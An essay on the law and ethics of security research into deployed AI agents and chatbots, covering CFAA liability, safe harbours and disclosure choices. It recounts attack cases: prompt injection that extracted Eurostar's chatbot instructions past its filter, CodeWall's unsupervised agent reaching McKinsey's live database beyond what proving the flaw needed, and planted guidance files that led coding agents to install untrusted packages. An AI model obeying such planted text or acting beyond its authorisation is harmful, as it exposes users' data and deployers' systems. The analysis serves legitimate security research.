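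### What "authorisation" means in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984, is the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States. Its central provision covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. The law applies to practically every computer on the internet. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a company can sue, typically if it has lost at least $5,000.

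US courts long disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, used his login for a police database to look up information for money, although the rules allowed searches only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act. A person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from areas of a computer, "such as files, folders, or databases", that are off limits to that person. Van Buren's login gave him access to the database, so his motive didn't matter.

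In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court called its test under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, explains that the CFAA is now a trespass law, so a person must get past a closed gate to violate it, and breaking a promise is not enough. But the Court did not fully define a gate. One footnote points towards authentication, such as a password check, while another leaves open whether limits in contracts or policies also count. Kerr prefers the authentication test and distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps".

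The test often gives a usable answer for ordinary web flaws. An easily guessed password, like the one on McHire's test account, probably still counts as a closed gate. The test is harder to apply to an agent, because the user stays on the permitted side of every gate while the agent fetches the data.

### When an agent hands over data on request

Suppose a customer logs in to the online shop and persuades its agent to show somebody else's order. The customer had permission to talk to the agent, which had permission to read every order. Only a sentence in the agent's instructions restricted the customer's access to other people's orders.

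Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who deliberately words a message to get past the limits on a model's output gains unauthorised access, because those limits are code-based gates. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, which Kerr considers illegal even though it also works through a text box that is open to everyone. Kilovaty admits that it is hard to say whether a model's restrictions are a real barrier or a speed bump. The article is mostly about getting models to write dangerous content, but the comparison fits the extraction of customer records better, because those are stored in a database.

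Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, find support in the *Van Buren* opinion both for and against holding a customer liable when an agent retrieves off-limits information for them. Some passages describe a person "entering" a forbidden area. On that reading, the customer has not entered anything, and resembles a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Under other passages, it matters only whether the person obtained information from an off-limits area, so it makes no difference that the agent retrieved it. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not certain.

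The analysis also covers a separate provision on causing damage, which means impairing data or a system. Courts have generally held that a leak alone isn't damage, but they have otherwise read "damage" broadly. One appeals court applied it to a union's email campaign that clogged a company's inboxes.

| What the researcher does | Liability for obtaining information | Liability for causing damage |
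|---|---|---|
| Gets into a private AI system without permission and extracts data | Almost certain | Unlikely, though the company may claim the cost of its response |
| Talks a public agent into revealing data | Unsettled | Unlikely |
| Changes how the agent behaves for other users | Unsettled, and only if the researcher also obtains information | Plausible, especially if the change lasts |
| Plants text that somebody else's agent reads | Weaker, because another person's use of the agent triggers the access | Depends on the harm and the researcher's intent |

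The last row covers the kind of prompt injection that matters most for deployed agents. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that nobody bypasses an access restriction in this case, because the attacker writes only where writing is allowed and the agent opens the records with valid credentials. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, even a thief might not be liable under the provision on unauthorised access. Khanna wants Congress to extend the law to cover agents diverted from their users' purposes, and wants deployers to owe a duty of reasonable care. The first change would make the law apply to criminals who use this method, but without an exemption it would also apply to researchers who plant a harmless test message.

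Whether the shop's customer trespassed probably depends on what the customer knew and did. If the agent reveals a stranger's order in reply to a vague question, the customer's conduct is hard to call intentional trespass. The comparison with SQL injection becomes much stronger if the agent refuses and the customer rewords the request until it reveals the order. The customer may not be able to rely on the weakness of the barrier as a defense, since most hacking succeeds because a barrier was weak.

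### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on the related question of who is accessing a website when an agent acts on it. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that such tools were not welcome in its store, and sued in November 2025. A district court barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026. It reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customers had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

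That reasoning followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule: a platform can withdraw a third party's permission, and access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised even if the users consent.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. It held that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one accessing the site. It also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people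 criminals for shopping with an agent. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, thinks the court got both the law and the technology right.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court turned down another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, leaving the ruling in place. But the ruling is narrow, and the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, so a researcher who keeps testing after a company's written demand to stop still takes a serious risk.

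The case doesn't settle the legal position of the shop's customer, and either side could cite it. A prosecutor could argue that the shop's agent is also a tool and that the customer who directs it is the person accessing the orders. The customer could reply that the court based its ruling on which computer contacted which. The customer's computer contacted only the chat service, and the shop's software queried the database. For planted text, the ruling fits Khanna's account fairly well, because it attributes the access to whoever is using the agent, not to whoever wrote the text.

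The ruling is less reassuring for anyone who uses an autonomous tool to test other companies' systems. Ropes & Gray warn that a court may rule differently if an agent contacts a third party's servers directly. If the tool is not a person, a court will look for the person or company behind it.

### Prosecutors, private claims and copyright

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its policy, *9-48.000*, defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make the kind of product or service tested safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. A researcher should therefore never make publication depend on payment, especially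 since a company may mistake an ordinary reminder for a threat, as someone at Eurostar did when the security firm Pen Test Partners followed up on a report.

The policy also limits charges under the CFAA for exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors will bring them only if computer code or configuration divides the system into areas, not if only the terms of service do. They will not treat a made-up account on a hiring or rental site as a crime merely because the site's terms forbid it. This helps a researcher who creates two test accounts to see whether an agent mixes them up. But the manual gives accessing another user's account as an example of conduct that prosecutors may charge. It does not specify whether an instruction to a language model counts as "configuration".

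The policy creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court, and the department could change it, as Albert and colleagues point out. It also binds only federal prosecutors, so states can still prosecute researchers under their own anti-hacking laws, and companies can still sue.

A company that sues under the CFAA may be able to count the cost of investigating the researcher's access towards the $5,000 loss threshold, because the law counts the cost of responding as loss. This is open to dispute, since *Van Buren* suggests that only technological harm counts. Even a weak claim can frighten a researcher who has to pay a lawyer. Albert and colleagues recall that the Boston transit authority sued students who planned a conference talk about riding the subway for free. It argued that the talk itself would break the CFAA's damage provision. The judge doubted this reading, but the case ended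 without a written opinion on the point. They also cite a copyright case in which OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI was defending itself, not bringing an anti-hacking claim, but its wording suggests how a company might describe an unwelcome test.

Breaking a company's terms of service can be a breach of contract even when it isn't a crime. In the Perplexity case, the court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ Labs, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Because hiQ had built a business on the data, the sum is a poor guide to what a court would award against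 someone who sent an agent twenty messages. Leaked instructions or documents may also lead to trade-secret claims, which the law firm Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* lists among the questions that prompt injection raises.

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act also forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on a program. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research. The Justice Department took its definition of such research from the same rulemaking. Unlike the department's policy, the exemption also protects researchers against private claims under Section 1201.

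The section 1201 exemption applies to a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. It therefore suits a coding agent installed on the researcher's own laptop much better than a hotel chain's hosted agent. In 2024 the Librarian declined to add an exemption for research on generative AI, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over accounts, not from section 1201. That was a fair point about hosted systems. A guest's booking is also not normally a copyrighted work, so someone testing whether an agent leaks records has less to fear from section 1201 than from the CFAA.

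### McKinsey's Lilli

The main question in a 2026 case was whether a company's disclosure policy can provide the missing permission. CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, ran its own autonomous agent against Lilli, an internal AI system that more than 43,000 employees of the consultancy McKinsey use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. The agent had no login, and no person supervised each step. Zenity, by contrast, had tested a copy of a different McKinsey agent.

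CodeWall's tool found an ordinary SQL injection flaw in a part of Lilli that did not require a login. The tool had read and write access to the whole live database within two hours, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. The company's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the run cost $20 in AI usage. CodeWall reported that the flaw exposed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have quietly changed the advice Lilli gave consultants.

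| Date (2026) | Event, by CodeWall's account |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The tool finds the flaw and begins exploring the database |
| 1 March | CodeWall emails a summary to McKinsey's security team |
| 2 March | McKinsey asks for evidence and closes the exposed parts of the system |
| 9 March | CodeWall publishes |

CodeWall advertised that its tool had suggested McKinsey as a target by itself, citing the consultancy's public disclosure policy, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model to pick out well-known organisations with such policies. A person therefore set the criteria and decided to go ahead, so it would be hard to blame the software for the choice.

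Price said that following the policy "(in our view) counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". He also said that CodeWall requested safe harbour when it reported the flaw, and that McKinsey's staff read and amended the article before agreeing on a publication date.

Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, objects that a disclosure policy is not blanket permission to explore a live database. Neither CodeWall nor independent reports had confirmed that the policy covered Lilli. Kiledjian also finds that CodeWall's article does not clearly distinguish between what the tool could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. The large totals might be counts of rows rather than of records that anyone read.

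McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that client data or confidential client information "were accessed by this researcher or any other unauthorized third party". The statement does not contradict CodeWall's account, because it covers only client information and the database also held employees' accounts and searches. The phrase "any other unauthorized third party" implies that McKinsey did not regard CodeWall as authorised, though a press statement is a poor guide to a legal position. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* also describes the access as unauthorised, but its editors were not making a legal judgement.

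Price is partly right. A company that publishes a policy inviting tests has little basis to complain when someone runs one within its limits. But permission to look for a flaw normally ends once the researcher has proved it exists. CodeWall said it accessed only the minimum necessary, yet its article describes the tool combining two flaws to read individual employees' search histories. That is hard to justify as necessary when the first flaw had already exposed live data. McKinsey's later cooperation doesn't settle the matter, because what counts is whether CodeWall had permission at the time.

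Nobody has tested the question in court, and there is no sign that McKinsey wanted to. Under the Justice Department's policy, CodeWall could cite its prompt report and the lack of any disruption, but a sceptical prosecutor could reply that the article ended with an invitation to potential customers and that the tool had been free to act on a live system unsupervised. Ballard Spahr (2026) advises companies that test AI agents to record, before each test, the risks they assessed, their plan to contain the agent and who approved the test. For CodeWall, the most useful record would have been a written limit on how much data the tool could open.

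### What a safe harbour covers

A company can remove much of this doubt by stating in its policy that it authorises good-faith testing and will not sue. The best policies also waive any conflicting terms of service and any claim under section 1201. Such a statement protects researchers far more than a reporting address alone, because liability under the CFAA depends on whether access was authorised. It doesn't bind prosecutors, but they would struggle to prove unauthorised access if the computer's owner had agreed to the testing.

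Safe harbour terms written for ordinary software may not clearly cover someone who tries to get around a model's instructions through prompting. HackerOne published a separate safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 to address this. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, to refrain from legal action over it and to exempt it from restrictive terms. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.

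That limit matters for a deployed agent. Suppose the vendor of the hotel chain's booking platform has adopted HackerOne's text and the chain has no policy at all. A researcher who tests the chain's agent has the vendor's permission to probe the platform, but the vendor cannot permit access to the chain's reservation system or waive the chain's terms of service or right to sue. It also has no authority over the guests' data. If the agent returns a stranger's booking, the vendor's promise doesn't protect the researcher from legal action by the chain.

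A promise from the chain alone would also leave the researcher at legal risk, because the chain can allow tests of its own settings and records, but the vendor may forbid attacks on a platform that 200 other companies share. The firm that maintains the tool server is less of a concern, because the chain runs its own copy. If an outside firm hosted the server, the researcher would need that firm's permission too.

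The Justice Department's policy reduces this risk slightly. Prosecutors will not charge a researcher with access "without authorization" if anyone with the authority to permit the access had permitted it, and for some computers either the vendor or the deployer may have that authority. Private claimants have made no similar commitment about when they will sue.

Vendors could close most of the gap by contractually requiring each customer either to accept good-faith testing or to state publicly that it does not. Until they do, a researcher can stay within the vendor's promise by building an agent with invented records on a trial account, but this cannot show that a particular hotel has given its agent too much access. To test for that, the researcher must either get the hotel's consent or accept some legal risk and use only their own bookings.

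### Protection by law in other countries

A law protecting researchers applies to every owner of a system, while a company's promise binds only that company. Belgium and Portugal have passed such laws.

| Country | Protection for research without the owner's consent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Exemption from hacking offences, if the researcher reports promptly and does no more than necessary | In force since February 2023; revised in 2024 |
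| Portugal | Exemption for research in the public interest, with a list of forbidden techniques | Passed in December 2025; in force since April 2026 |
| Germany | Draft exemption for people who intend to find and report a flaw | Ministry draft of November 2024, never passed |
| United Kingdom | Promised reform, with the terms of any defence to be settled | Government commitment of May 2026 |

To qualify for Belgium's exemption, a researcher must send a first notice to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding a flaw, send a full report within 72 hours, and not publish without the centre's agreement. The researcher therefore cannot set a deadline for publication, but the centre is a more neutral judge of timing than the company because it is a public body with no product to defend.

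Portugal requires researchers to report a vulnerability immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not disrupt the service, alter data or seek financial gain beyond normal professional pay, and they must delete any data within ten days of the repair. A firm that breaks into a system to attract customers, as CodeWall arguably did, might break the rule on financial gain. The law also forbids social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access. Albert and colleagues use social engineering as an analogy for prompt injection, but tricking an agent does not deceive a person, so the ban probably does not apply, though a Portuguese court could decide otherwise.

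German law punishes anyone who obtains specially protected data by getting past the protection, and it makes no general exception for good motives. In January 2024 a court fined a freelance programmer €3,000 for viewing a company's database with a password that was readable in the company's software. The programmer had found that the database exposed several hundred thousand shoppers' data. A higher court upheld the conviction that November. The justice ministry published a draft exemption for security researchers the same month, but the governing coalition collapsed within days and parliament never voted on it.

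The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who knowingly causes a computer "to perform any function" with intent to secure unauthorised access to data. This wording fits prompt injection better than the wording of the American law does, because a person who plants text for an agent is trying to make a computer perform a function. The debate over who "accessed" the data would therefore matter less in a British court. The Act has no defence for research in the public interest. In a 2020 survey by the CyberUp campaign, which wants the Act reformed, 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly.

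The British government was still reviewing the Computer Misuse Act in February 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In May it announced that it would reform the Act through the National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point but said the test would be whether the bill contained a clear, workable defence. The Record reported criticism that the planned protection was too limited. It also reported that a researcher had admitted to a senior police officer that their company had entered a criminal's network. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers in the United States similarly depend on prosecutors' restraint, but the Justice Department has put its policy in writing.

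National exemptions work poorly for hosted agents because testing one can involve several countries. If a researcher in Lisbon tests the website of a British hotel chain whose vendor keeps its servers in Germany, the Portuguese exemption would not stop a British or German prosecutor from applying domestic law. The researcher has reason to prefer consent from the companies, because consent can protect against private claims in several countries and weakens any charge of unauthorised access.

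### Ten American state bills

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills in seven American states. Four had become law by August 2026, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They require large developers of the most capable models to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

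Disclose.io, which campaigns for such safe harbours, expects the harm to be indirect. Many researchers use a language model to examine code or sort scan results. A developer with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks has more reason to refuse requests that resemble hacking, even from a researcher with permission. Bills in Michigan and Illinois refer to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and don't mention whether the system's owner had agreed. Illinois enacted narrower wording, close to California's, which covers attacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. That could still include an automated scanner on an authorised job.

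These bills concern disasters. The California group of laws applies to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far beyond any normal security test. Disclose.io accepts this but argues that developers will restrict the capabilities that could lead to such a disaster. This is plausible, and Disclose.io labels it an inference. AI companies were already refusing requests involving these capabilities before the bills existed, so it would be hard to show how many refusals the new laws cause.

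Connecticut's law has the best wording of the ten. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system, so a test with the owner's permission is not an attack. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but points out that it does not forbid developers from treating authorised tests as misuse. The definition also does not protect researchers who lack permission, as is usually the case for someone who notices a flaw in a hotel's or a shop's agent.

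## Whether to name the deployer

A company that doesn't object to a researcher's tests may still object to being named in the published account. Articles about flaws in ordinary software usually name the vendor, because customers need to know which program to update. Customers of a company with a flawed agent have nothing to update, so a researcher needs another reason to name the company.

### Five ways to publish

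Suppose the hotel chain's booking agent has shown guests' bookings to strangers. The researcher could write about it in any of five ways.

| Choice | What the researcher would publish | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the deployer before a fix | This chain's agent is showing bookings to strangers | Its guests, and attackers |
| Name the deployer after a fix | This chain's agent showed bookings to strangers until May | Guests whose bookings may have leaked |
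| Name only the vendor | This platform mixed up visitors' conversations | The vendor's other customers |
| Describe the deployer without naming it | A large hotel chain's agent leaked bookings | Companies with similar agents |
| Publish totals | Six of fifty hotel agents leaked bookings | Regulators, and people who build such agents |

The researcher can also change this choice later, for example by publishing only a total in spring and naming the companies in autumn, once they have fixed the vulnerabilities.

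Public reports have named several well-known deployers, including McDonald's and the computer maker Lenovo. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes flaws in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot that could let attackers steal session cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. Lenovo patched the chatbot. The train operator Eurostar got much worse publicity than Lenovo, although its flaws were much less serious.

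### The Eurostar chatbot

Eurostar runs trains between Britain and continental Europe, and its website has a chatbot for general questions. Ross Donald, who works for the British security firm Pen Test Partners, came across the chatbot while planning a trip from London. Nobody had hired the firm to test it, and Donald worked under Eurostar's published disclosure policy. His post, *Eurostar AI vulnerability: when a chatbot goes off the rails*, appeared on 22 December 2025. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes it at length.

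Donald found four weaknesses in Eurostar's chatbot. The server checked only the newest message in a conversation and trusted the earlier ones, although a visitor could alter them. This let Donald get past the content filter and use prompt injection to obtain the chatbot's instructions and the name of its model. Donald could also make the chatbot return web code that ran in the visitor's own chat window. Finally, the server did not properly check the identifiers of conversations and messages. Donald thought an attacker might combine the last two weaknesses to run code in another visitor's chat, but did not try it.

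The firm spent most of the summer trying to report these flaws. The dates come from City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* and Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Pen Test Partners emails its report to the address in Eurostar's policy and gets no answer |
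| 18 June | It writes again and gets no answer |
| 7 July | Donald's colleague Ken Munro contacts Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn |
| About a week later | Eurostar tells the firm to use its disclosure programme, which the firm had already done |
| 31 July | Eurostar says it has no record of the report |
| 22 December | Pen Test Partners publishes, 194 days after its first email |

After the first email arrived, Eurostar outsourced its disclosure programme and opened a new page with a form. The report disappeared in the changeover, and Donald wondered publicly how many other reports had disappeared too.

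SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that, during these exchanges, a security manager at Eurostar suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the flaws could look like blackmail. Some headlines make the stronger claim that Eurostar accused the researchers of blackmail. Both versions rest on Pen Test Partners' account. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none. Some suspicion of an unexpected message on a social network is understandable, because companies do receive extortion attempts. But this message concerned a report that the firm had sent twice to the address Eurostar had published.

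Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email. It is unclear how much Eurostar fixed. According to Willing, Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but Donald wrote that the firm still didn't know whether Eurostar had "even fully fixed every issue".

Eurostar told City AM that "no sensitive customer data was at risk", because the chatbot had no access to other systems and customers' data sat behind a login. Donald's findings are consistent with this, since the prompt injection did not expose anyone else's data. Eurostar's claim that it had addressed the issues "promptly" is harder to accept, because fifty days after the first email it was still telling the firm that it had no record of a report.

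### Reasons to name the deployer

The strongest reason to name the deployer is that it helps customers protect themselves. If the hotel chain's agent has leaked bookings, a guest who knows about the leak can distrust an email that quotes the right dates and asks for a card number. The law requires companies to tell people about some breaches, but rarely about a flaw that could have caused one, so the researcher's article may be the only way a guest finds out.

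How strongly this supports naming the company depends on whether customers need to do anything. Eurostar's passengers did not need to act, because the chatbot had no access to personal data and Eurostar had fixed at least some of the flaws by December. An article about the flaws could inform passengers but could hardly protect them. If the chatbot had held passport numbers, the same delay would have been a good reason to name the company much earlier.

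People who favour naming also argue that companies will repair flaws to protect their reputations. The study by Arora and colleagues supports this for software vendors, which patched faster after publication. No comparable study covers deployers, which may not control the repair. The Eurostar case doesn't show whether publicity speeds up repairs by deployers, because the known repairs came before the publicity. Fear of publicity may have prompted them, or Eurostar's staff may have finally read the report.

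Naming a deployer can also damage its reputation more than the flaw warrants. According to a critic of the report, Donald conceded that the issues "weren't desperately serious". City AM nevertheless ran a headline saying that the chatbot had left customers exposed, and Hackread called the flaws critical. TechRadar's headline, *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, sounds alarming despite the qualifiers "almost" and "possible". If minor flaws bring much the same headlines as major ones, companies learn to worry more about researchers than about the flaws they find.

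Naming the company also lets other people check the claim. The critic, who writes as mldangelo and works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing AI systems, checked Donald's claims soon after the post appeared. mldangelo counts a finding as a vulnerability only if someone crossed a security boundary and demonstrated harm, and most of Donald's findings did not meet that standard. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts themselves, so obtaining one is not inherently harmful. The web code ran only in the window of the person who had asked for it, and bounty programmes usually refuse flaws of that kind. mldangelo agreed that Eurostar should fix that flaw and considered the rest sensible engineering advice.

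This is mostly persuasive, and it fits Microsoft's rule that a flaw must affect somebody other than the attacker. But it sets too high a standard of proof for the unchecked identifiers. To prove that they let one visitor into another's chat, Donald would have had to try it on a live site, which mldangelo accepts was out of scope. A researcher who stops at that point has weaker evidence because they behaved well. The fair response is to call the flaw unproven, as Donald did.

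mldangelo's criticism depended on the technical detail in Donald's post, and the same detail about an unnamed train operator would have supported nearly all of it. The name added something else. Journalists could ask Eurostar for its side, and Eurostar could answer in public that the chatbot had no access to customer data. Outsiders can't inspect Eurostar's systems to confirm that answer, but they can hold the company to it if contrary evidence appears.

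### Two accounts without names

Rein Security, which sells security products, published a finding in July 2026 without naming the deployer. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) describes flaws in "a major retailer's" assistant that an attacker could combine to get past its security controls. Rein's Agent Breakers team found them on 12 March, 131 days before the article. Rein used the case to argue that LLM gateways, filters between users and a language model, give too little protection.

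Readers can judge whether such an attack is plausible, but they can't check whether it happened as Rein described. Journalists can't ask an unnamed retailer for comment, and the retailer can't dispute the account without identifying itself. The retailer may also have used an unusually weak gateway or set it up badly, in which case its failure is poor evidence about gateways in general. Rein may well be right, since filters for hostile text have known limits, but the case adds little to the argument while only Rein and the retailer can examine it.

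In late August 2026, a start-up called Pandex published totals from a study of guidance files, which are text files on websites that summarise the site for AI agents and often explain how to install its software. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) reports that the researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, about 2% of the domains, the files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. Anyone could register those names and decide what an agent would find there.

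The researchers registered a handful of them and supplied code that contacted their server when a computer ran it. The first response came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. One from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen followed, some from start-ups. The code also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included the coding agents Claude (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Hermes (Nous Research).

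Pandex identifies the agents but describes their deployers only as "companies you have definitely heard of". Others can still check part of the study because guidance files are public. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 such files and found that a few contained prompt injections. Another team could use a similar archive to repeat Pandex's search for unregistered names and to settle the discrepancy between the file counts reported by Schneier (8,265) and Tom's Hardware (8,565). But nobody outside Pandex can confirm which companies' computers responded, because only Pandex has its server's records.

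| Case | What readers could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostar | The company's reply, and the reasoning behind each finding | That the flaws worked as described, that Eurostar fixed them all, and that the chatbot could not reach customer data |
| Rein Security's retailer | Whether an attack of this kind is plausible | That the retailer's assistant had these flaws, and that they were typical |
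| Pandex's guidance files | The public files, and who owns the names in them | That agents at Fortune 500 companies ran the code |

Pandex wanted to show that a mistake was common among websites and that agents acted on it. Readers can understand that from totals, without the companies' names. Rein's vague description of the retailer worked less well because Rein drew a general conclusion from that single case, so the retailer's identity and set-up mattered much more.

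Not naming the companies may also have protected the researchers. Pandex's code had run on other companies' computers without their agreement, and a company named in the news would have had more reason to consider legal action.

A researcher who withholds the deployer's name can make the account more credible by showing the evidence to an independent coordinator or journalist. That person could learn the retailer's name, speak to its staff, and confirm publicly that the flaw existed and that the retailer had repaired it. Readers would still have to trust that person, but they would not have to take the word of a company with something to sell.

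### Reasons to leave the name out

The most obvious objection to naming a deployer is that it tells attackers where to look. This is usually reason enough to withhold the name until the vulnerability is fixed, but it matters little after a complete fix, because the published attack no longer works. Most fixes for prompt injection are partial. A researcher has more reason to withhold a hotel chain's name if the chain has only added a filter than if it has also removed the agent's access to bookings.

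If an article describes the deployer only as a major retailer with an AI shopping assistant, an attacker could still identify it by testing the limited number of companies that fit. Most customers, however, have no lawful or practical way to find out whether the article is about their own retailer. Leaving out the name also puts the company's competitors under suspicion for a flaw they may not have.

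Another objection is that the public blames the deployer for its vendor's mistake. Some headlines about the McHire flaw named only McDonald's, although Paradox.ai had made the faulty product. The usual reply is that the deployer chose the vendor and gave it people's data, so it owes those people an explanation. That is sound, but it doesn't justify singling out one of the vendor's customers. If 200 companies had the same fault, the one in the headline is there because a researcher happened to test it. The researcher can name the vendor in the article's title and state plainly which company made the mistake, but editors may still prefer the more famous name.

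The third objection is that naming deployers could discourage companies from publishing disclosure policies. Eurostar had published a policy that invited reports, Pen Test Partners relied on it, and Eurostar ended up in the news. CodeWall's software picked McKinsey partly because McKinsey had such a policy. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company without a policy attracts fewer tests and less publicity, and advise a hotel chain not to publish one.

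The Eurostar coverage supports a different conclusion. Hackread, SiliconANGLE and Briefly all put blackmail in their headlines, because Eurostar's treatment of the researchers made a better story than the flaws. If Eurostar had answered in June, journalists would have had only four modest weaknesses to report, in a chatbot without access to customer data. The lesson for other companies is to have somebody read the reports, and to forward messages from the old address when the programme moves. Nobody has measured how naming deployers affects the number of disclosure policies, so it is unknown whether companies have drawn that lesson or the lawyer's.

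Researchers can make a disclosure policy look worthwhile by giving companies credit, for example by reporting that a company replied within a day and fixed the flaw within a week. They should apply the same naming rule to companies that have no policy, because naming only the companies that invited reports rewards the others for staying unreachable.

### When other deployers have the same flaw

In the cases so far, the flaw affected only one company, or the vendor had already fixed it for everyone. If other deployers are still exposed, the article may put them at risk even if the company it names is safe.

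When the platform fault mixes up guests' conversations, the hotel chain switches its agent off the same day, but the vendor needs another three weeks to fix the platform. Naming only the chain during that time could still expose the vendor's 200 other customers. A website's chat window often loads from the vendor's own web address, so a reader can find out which platform the chain uses and then look for other sites with the same window. Naming only the vendor doesn't help much either, because vendors tend to list their customers in advertising. The researcher should therefore hold back both names until the platform is safe. After that, the article should name the vendor, and also the chain if its guests' conversations may have leaked.

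The order of disclosure should be different for the faulty tool server. The 40 other hotel groups that run it must install a patch, and they can't do so unless the advisory names the software. Naming the hotel chain wouldn't help them, but it could show an attacker that hotels use this server and which kinds of records it returns. The researcher can name the tool server on the day the patch is released and leave out the chain until the other groups have had a few weeks to install the patch.

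Mistakes in settings are harder to handle, because nobody can fix them for everyone. If one hotel chain has let its agent change prices, others have probably done the same, and nobody has a list of them. A researcher who waits for all of them to correct their settings may never publish. The researcher can immediately send hotels a general warning that names no one, and could name the chain once it has withdrawn the permission and the warning has had time to circulate. By then, attackers would learn almost nothing from the name that they couldn't learn from the warning.

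Pandex's study is a strong case for withholding the names of both the websites and the companies whose agents ran the code. The owners of the 120 websites could each correct a file, but until they did, a list of the sites would have shown criminals where to find unclaimed packages. Naming the companies would have been worse, since their agents might well obey the next faulty file too. Pandex did discuss at least one website by name. A passage that a reader quoted beneath Schneier's article describes the mistake in the guidance file of Clerk, a software company, as the "cleanest proof" of the problem. Discussing one example, ideally after it has been corrected, lets readers examine the flaw without exposing the other 119 websites.

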